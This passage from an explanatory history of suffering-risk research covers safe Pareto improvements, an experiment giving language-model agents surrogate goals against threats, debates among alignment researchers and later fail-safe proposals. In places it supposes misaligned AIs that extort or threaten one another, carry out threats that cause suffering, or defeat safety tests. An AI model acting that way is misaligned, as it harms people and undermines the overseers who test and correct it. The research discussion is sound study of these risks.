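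Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that representatives never choose an option when another is better whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Their central theorem is that new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement exactly when every possible result of the old instructions corresponds only to results of the new ones that are at least as good for everyone. Under their two assumptions, deciding whether a game has such an improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

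Agents can reject a scheme even when it would benefit all of them. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes an agent that would normally demand 50 per cent of a disputed resource, but may demand 60 per cent if it expects the other side to join a scheme that makes conflict harmless. The other side may foresee this and refuse to join. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each agent would prefer to take part, but these include assumptions about what agents believe and how well they can check each other's commitments.

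DiGiovanni also worries that developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center has begun testing whether language models make commitments that would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, but very limited staff capacity has slowed the work.

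### Surrogate goals in language-model agents

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make language models treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money on spreading rumours about a restaurant owner who refuses to pay for a place in its business directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

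In preliminary tests, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. The team wrote more elaborate instructions to produce varied but sensible behaviour, so the results come from models it had already steered.

The simplest method explained surrogate goals in the prompt and asked the model to adopt one. A second method used three separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The last prompt didn't mention burning money, so the model couldn't refuse merely because the threat was harmless. A third method did the same with a model that had extra training in translating threats. The fourth trained a model directly to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way, typically with 69 scenarios for training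 and 32 for testing.

The team sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the models gave in. Direct training came closest to matching the responses to ordinary threats, followed closely by the three-step method. The simple prompt did much worse. The comparison between the best two is weaker than it looks because the team trained only GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so often that the three-step method gave valid results in only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

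Oesterheld and colleagues also tested Baumann's requirement that a surrogate goal should not interfere with other goals. They wrote 1,216 situations in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. By their rough conversion, the three-step method changed the probability that a model would do so by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Direct training changed it by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed it by just over 5 points when the model reasoned step by step, and by more than 10 when it didn't. The prompt also sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's benchmark scores, mostly because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's.

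The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones might follow the simple prompt better. More importantly, the threats were fixed texts, with no opponent choosing what to target. The experiment therefore shows that a model can respond to two kinds of threat in nearly the same way, but doesn't test whether a threatener would believe this and switch to burning money. The team also made the agents care equally about both threats, which gives a threatener no reason to prefer the harmless one. To give it one, they suggested making agents slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats.

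Real negotiations offer more choices than paying or refusing. For example, a business owner who faces a hostile advertising campaign can respond with his own advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues did not know what the equivalent response would be when the threat is to burn money.

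## How other researchers responded and what the authors later thought

Gloor expected alignment researchers to be the most open to safety nets. He thought the challenge with projects that take no precautions was getting them to care about any proposal at all. The group therefore had to start by persuading other people in AI safety.

### The debate about Daniel's talk

Max Daniel gave his Boston talk in June 2017 to people new to the subject. In the written version, the Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017), he called reducing s-risks the institute's main focus and defined them as risks of suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means large relative to expected future suffering. Gloor later explained the advantage of this definition over one based on past suffering on Earth: any s-risk that people can do something about is automatically a top priority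 for anyone focused on suffering in the long-term future. But nobody can tell whether a scenario qualifies without first estimating how much suffering the future will contain.

The talk drew more than 100 comments on a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One reader called it the most important thing they had read there in a long time. They had ignored s-risks because these seemed much less likely than extinction, but now they pictured the possible superintelligences as a flat plain with a tall peak in the middle and a very deep pit around the peak. The peak is a fully aligned AI, the pit contains AIs that are almost aligned, and the plain contains AIs that kill everyone without much suffering. The reader would prefer the plain if people aiming for the peak were more likely to land in the pit.

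Paul Christiano was more sceptical. He agreed that anyone who considers an s-risk a million times as bad as extinction should work mainly on s-risks, but he didn't accept the figure of a million. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction and that the available measures against them were perhaps 10 times less effective. If those guesses are right, working on s-risks is the better choice only for someone who thinks an s-risk is more than 1,000 times as bad as extinction.

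He also warned against a mistake in handling moral uncertainty, which the table illustrates with invented numbers. In its example, there is an even chance that future minds could enjoy happiness as intense as the worst suffering, in which case extinction would forfeit something of enormous value.

| | Loss from an s-risk | Loss from extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness can match the worst suffering | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1 |
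| Happiness cannot match it | 2,000,000 | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| Average | 2,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

The average loss from an s-risk is only about twice the average loss from extinction, which is the comparison that matters when choosing between them. Averaging the two ratios instead would lead someone to conclude that an s-risk is a million times as bad as extinction. Christiano thought there was a more than 25 per cent chance that good experiences can be produced as efficiently as bad ones.

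Carl Shulman, whose point about easily satisfied AIs had influenced Gloor's report, expected that engineers with fine control over a nervous system or a digital mind could make extreme pleasure as intense as extreme pain. He argued that extreme pain is easier to cause today because evolution had to protect the brain's reward system from shortcuts. Animals would eagerly seek out an easy source of intense pleasure, but not an easy source of agony.

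David Althaus replied to the same question by arguing that a future can be terrible in more ways than it can be very good, because a single serious failure is enough to make it terrible, whereas a very good future has to avoid pain, loneliness, injustice and much else all at once. He and Shulman could both be right, since his argument is about how likely each kind of future is and Shulman's is about how good or bad it could be.

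Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, wanted to keep civilisation going until people understood ethics well enough to answer such questions. Christiano objected that this wouldn't satisfy someone who cares only about suffering. He thought almost all s-risks arose because some civilisations hate suffering, which gives others a reason to threaten them with it. Dai found it just as plausible that the civilisations that hate suffering reduce it overall.

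Gloor also took part, and made more modest claims about s-risks than the enthusiastic reader did. He was confident that s-risks should come first only for people who give far more weight to reducing suffering than to promoting happiness. He didn't believe that happiness could be produced as efficiently as suffering, but thought people who did should probably prioritize preventing extinction. He was also concerned that his 2016 report and his article with Althaus hadn't conveyed why more people should worry about s-risks.

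Some of the difficulty was in how the idea was presented. One reader ridiculed the statement that s-risks are "roughly as severe as factory farming", until Tomasik explained that severity meant how bad things are for each individual, regardless of the number of victims. Another lost interest before reaching a definition, and Daniel then added one at the top. The same reader disliked arguments from fiction, which Daniel had used to introduce the idea. A third reader thought the short name "s-risk" had helped, since earlier articles had hidden similar ideas behind obscure terms.

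The participants mostly discussed whether s-risks deserve priority and said little about how to design a safer AI. The best direct measure Christiano could think of was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion.

A year later, the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), hosted by Lucas Perry, covered fail-safe measures somewhat more fully. Sotala described a fallback goal and repeated Gloor's warnings about choosing the criteria and triggering the switch at the right time. He also suggested giving an AI the objective of buying time so that people could solve alignment more carefully. Perry didn't object to these ideas or examine them.

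### Reviews and funding

From 2016, a pseudonymous author published yearly surveys of AI safety research to help donors choose among organisations. Sotala commented on an early one, suggesting that it include the institute and linking to Gloor's report and Oesterheld's note on backup utility functions. Another reader asked him to disclose his interest in future, and he confirmed that he worked at the institute.

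The 2017 survey nevertheless mentioned neither the institute nor its proposals. The institute's small size is unlikely to be the reason, because the survey covered AI Impacts, which had a budget of around 60,000 dollars. The survey's author judged organisations mainly by their papers and complained of having much less time than before. Sotala and Gloor's journal article may also have come out too late in the year to be included.

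The omission may mean that the survey's author had read the work and disliked it, or had never opened it. In the next year's survey, the author wrote that researchers in the field usually ignored work they thought poor instead of criticising it, which took little effort and annoyed nobody. The author thought this custom had a serious drawback, because newcomers can't tell which papers others have quietly dismissed and may waste time on them, but mostly followed it anyway.

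The documented criticism from leading researchers is about whether s-risks should be a priority. Much of the evidence on how researchers responded to backup goals and dummy goals is a lack of comment, which doesn't show that anyone considered and rejected them.

Funding is also hard to interpret. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $3.75 million over three years, largely because one reviewer was impressed by its work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. In 2019 it also funded the Effective Altruism Foundation, the parent organisation of the Foundational Research Institute. The Foundational Research Institute was turning to other research by then, so the grant is weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of fail-safe design.

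### What Gloor and Baumann came to think

The harshest judgement on the 2016 proposals came from inside the group, in an unsigned, undated comment under *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*. The writer refers to ideas "I suggested" in the 2016 report, and Gloor is the report's only author, so the comment is almost certainly his. It links to the report at the institute's old web address, which suggests that he wrote it before the institute changed its name in March 2020.

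Gloor now considered most of his suggestions "inapplicable" and far too "clumsy" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment. He disliked many of the ideas on Baumann's list for similar reasons. He didn't assess the proposals individually, so it isn't clear which he would have kept, though he did want to see more research on surrogate goals.

He also didn't explain why the others were clumsy. One possible reason is that a backup goal replaces the AI's whole purpose with a cruder one when a test fails, whereas the alignment methods he recommended in his 2018 essay give people time to find and correct mistakes. "Inapplicable" may refer to designs that assume the goal is written in one place in the code. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit the problems the proposals ran into.

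The report doesn't record this change of mind. The later edition has a more modest subtitle than the one Gloor first published, but it doesn't explain the change. It also keeps the same date and the same abstract, which describes the fail-safe approach as especially promising. The new subtitle is therefore poor evidence of when anyone's priorities changed.

Baumann also changed his approach. Individual s-risk scenarios tend to be highly speculative, so he later turned to risk factors, which are conditions that make s-risks more likely or more severe without directly causing them. He took the idea from disaster prevention, where bad government, for example, doesn't cause an earthquake but can increase deaths by delaying rescue.

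A list of risk factors is useful even to someone who can't predict which AI design will fail, but it gives engineers less practical guidance. For example, "improve governance" is sensible advice, but an engineer can't use it to write a safer goal.

### The move to conflict and cooperation

Clifton's 2019 research agenda made conflict among powerful AIs the institute's main subject. Gloor's comment gives the clearest reason for preferring this kind of work. He listed bargaining and threats among the topics he thought were much more likely to reduce s-risks than the rest of alignment research.

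Christiano, an outsider, had reached a similar view. Of the scenarios in Daniel's talk, he thought only conflict and unknown causes were plausible sources of "optimized suffering", which is suffering that an agent produces on purpose and as efficiently as it can. He thought that even someone who cares only about suffering should ignore every other kind of suffering.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI spends 1 per cent of its resources on workers that suffer slightly, with an intensity of 1. Another AI with the same resources spends only 0.01 per cent of them on carrying out a threat, but it has searched for the worst possible experience and reaches an intensity of 10,000. The first causes 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 units of suffering and the second causes 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 unit, which is 100 times as much suffering from a hundredth of the resources.

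The result depends on how much worse deliberate suffering can be than accidental suffering, which nobody knows, and on how often agents carry out threats. In the discussion of Daniel's talk, Gloor himself had argued that most of the suffering in the "pit" around an aligned AI would be accidental and far from optimised. If accidental suffering is common enough, it could still account for most of the total.

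Work on cooperation also had the advantage of being easier to share with people who have other priorities. Sotala had told the Future of Life Institute that better cooperation between people with different values would help against both extinction and s-risks. He said arms races were one thing that could make it harder to build an AI with good values.

These views all favor the direction the institute took, but that doesn't show that any of them caused the decision. The new agenda also didn't address part of the old problem, since better bargaining wouldn't stop a lone misaligned AI with no rivals from filling its factories with miserable workers.

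### A return to the older question

Some years later, Gloor urged alignment researchers to work on this problem themselves. He argued that the best ways to reduce s-risks from AI often require a detailed understanding of how developers design and train the systems. The people who had worked on s-risks until then had come to the subject because they cared about suffering, and most had not specialised in this area. He asked alignment researchers not to assume that the s-risk community was already doing all the necessary work.

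He suggested several features of an AI that developers might be able to influence even if they can't fully align it. They could follow Yudkowsky's principle of keeping designs far from the worst possible goals. They could train early systems to consider only the near future, or otherwise keep them from modelling distant superintelligences, presumably to make them harder to threaten. They could also try to avoid creating powerful AIs that don't care about people and have little to lose, since these have little reason to hold back in a conflict.

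Another suggestion was to prevent AIs from acquiring something like the "dark tetrad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. These traits evolved in humans, and Gloor worried that training might produce similar instincts in an AI. An AI could have these traits without an explicit goal of causing suffering, so a check for a reversed sign would not find them.

In 2016 he had asked developers to install a second utility function. Now he asked them to look for tendencies that would make a misaligned AI more or less dangerous. He admitted that it might still be too early for this, but he thought alignment researchers would be the first to notice when useful work became possible.

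Others took up the question in similar terms. In 2024 the researcher Lukas Finnveden published project ideas on backup plans for misaligned AI. In 2025 came Stastny's experiment with language models. By 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk was studying harmful tendencies in AI systems and the personas that language models adopt, alongside its work on surrogate goals.

A related proposal, which its supporters call suffering-focused AI governance, extends the question from engineering to public policy. They observe that most AI policy proposals address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or economic disruption. They want to ask how well each proposal would also reduce suffering, and how to change it if it would not. The subjects they consider neglected include animals, the long-term future and artificial minds that might suffer. They believe that AI policy still pays little attention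 to suffering, as Baumann had predicted for the technical field.

### Whether the work is too speculative

Perry asked Sotala why people shouldn't ignore a subject that many listeners would find esoteric and speculative. Sotala replied that a risk deserves work if it is severe, it has a reasonable chance of happening and people can affect it. He thought s-risks met all three conditions. He added that much of the work against them was also worth doing for other reasons, such as preventing extinction, and that research into minds that function without suffering might help people living now. He gave the example of pain asymbolia, in which patients still feel pain but it doesn't bother them.

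This is a good defence of work that overlaps with other aims, but a weaker defence of backup goals or suffering detectors, which few people would build unless they already took s-risks seriously.

The probabilities were also much less certain than parts of the conversation implied. Perry called s-risks unlikely at the beginning and comparable to existential risks near the end, and Sotala agreed with the second description. When asked for a more formal comparison, Sotala knew of no such analysis for s-risks or for extinction risks in general. He had said earlier that some people at the institute thought extreme suffering might be more likely than extinction. Christiano guessed it was about 100 times less likely, so informed opinions differed by more than a factor of 100.

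Gloor later made part of the objection more strongly than the critics had. Researchers usually start with a known problem and look for a solution, but he and his colleagues had started with the worst outcomes they could imagine and then looked for ways these might happen. He warned that this makes bias likely. If someone estimates the danger of 100 scenarios, with some random error in each estimate, the scenario at the top of the list probably ranks there partly because its danger was overestimated. People who search for reasons a disaster might happen also tend to find them.

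This is made worse by the need to predict what happens after advanced AI arrives, when the world may be very different. Gloor answered that agents make some of the future more predictable, because they keep pursuing their goals in many different circumstances. Anyone who can shape the goals of the first powerful AIs therefore has a lasting influence without having to foresee every event.

This helps only if the goals stay the same and developers can shape them on purpose. Shaping goals on purpose is a large part of the alignment problem. Removing one harmful tendency may be easier than specifying everything people value, but developers would still have to show that the change lasts as the AI becomes more capable.

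Testing is difficult for the same reason. Experiments with small artificial failures, like Stastny's, can rule out methods that don't work even in easy cases, but they can't show that a method would work against an AI that understands it and tries to defeat it.

### Whether it distracts from alignment

Christiano considered work against extortion less urgent than alignment, because people have to solve alignment before they build an aligned AI but can deal with extortion afterwards, with its help. He made an exception for the case where alignment fails. Fail-safe measures are meant for that case, so his argument is weaker against them than against other work on s-risks.

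In his appeal to alignment researchers, Gloor gave another reason to set aside the old question of whether alignment work as a whole increases or reduces s-risks. He argued that AI companies will try to align their products whatever effective altruists do, so a few more or fewer researchers would probably change s-risks only slightly, and nobody can determine in which direction. He thought more targeted work should have a larger effect.

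He therefore recommended judging the two kinds of work as a package. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alignment project lowers the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points but adds 1 unit of expected suffering, while a smaller project aimed at s-risks removes 3 units. Donors who supported both projects would lower the risk of extinction and reduce expected suffering by 2 units overall. If nobody can find a targeted measure that works, however, their support would still lower the risk of extinction but would increase expected suffering.

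### Whether it depends on contested ethics

Sotala doubted that anyone would ever settle ethics to everyone's satisfaction. He suspected that many disagreements come down to intuitions that people get from their genes or their upbringing. He advised looking for measures that reduce the risk of either extinction or suffering without increasing the risk of the other, but recognised that this isn't always possible. For example, if some other disaster were about to kill everyone, people might want to switch on an AI that could prevent it but might also cause an s-risk.

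Christiano questioned one of the arguments for suffering-focused views. Most animals try to stay alive even when they risk terrible pain, which seems to suggest that life is worth the suffering. Supporters of these views reply that evolution would have produced a will to live however bad life was, so the will to live doesn't show that life is worth the suffering. Christiano pointed out that evolution also produced the horror of intense pain, so if an evolutionary origin discredits the will to live as evidence, it should discredit that horror too.

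Gloor tried to persuade alignment researchers without requiring them to adopt a suffering-focused view. He compared people who want a large and happy future to parents who want many children. Such parents have a duty to take reasonable precautions so that none of their children ends up predictably miserable, even if they expect most of them to be happy. He also did not rely on a pessimistic forecast. In the discussion that followed, he gave a less than 10 per cent chance that the wisest people in effective altruism, after a year of research, would expect the future to contain more bad than good by classical utilitarian standards.

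The comparison with parents supports precautions that take little away from a good future, such as a second check for sign errors. It is a much weaker argument for a strict test that would stop many sound AIs along with faulty ones.
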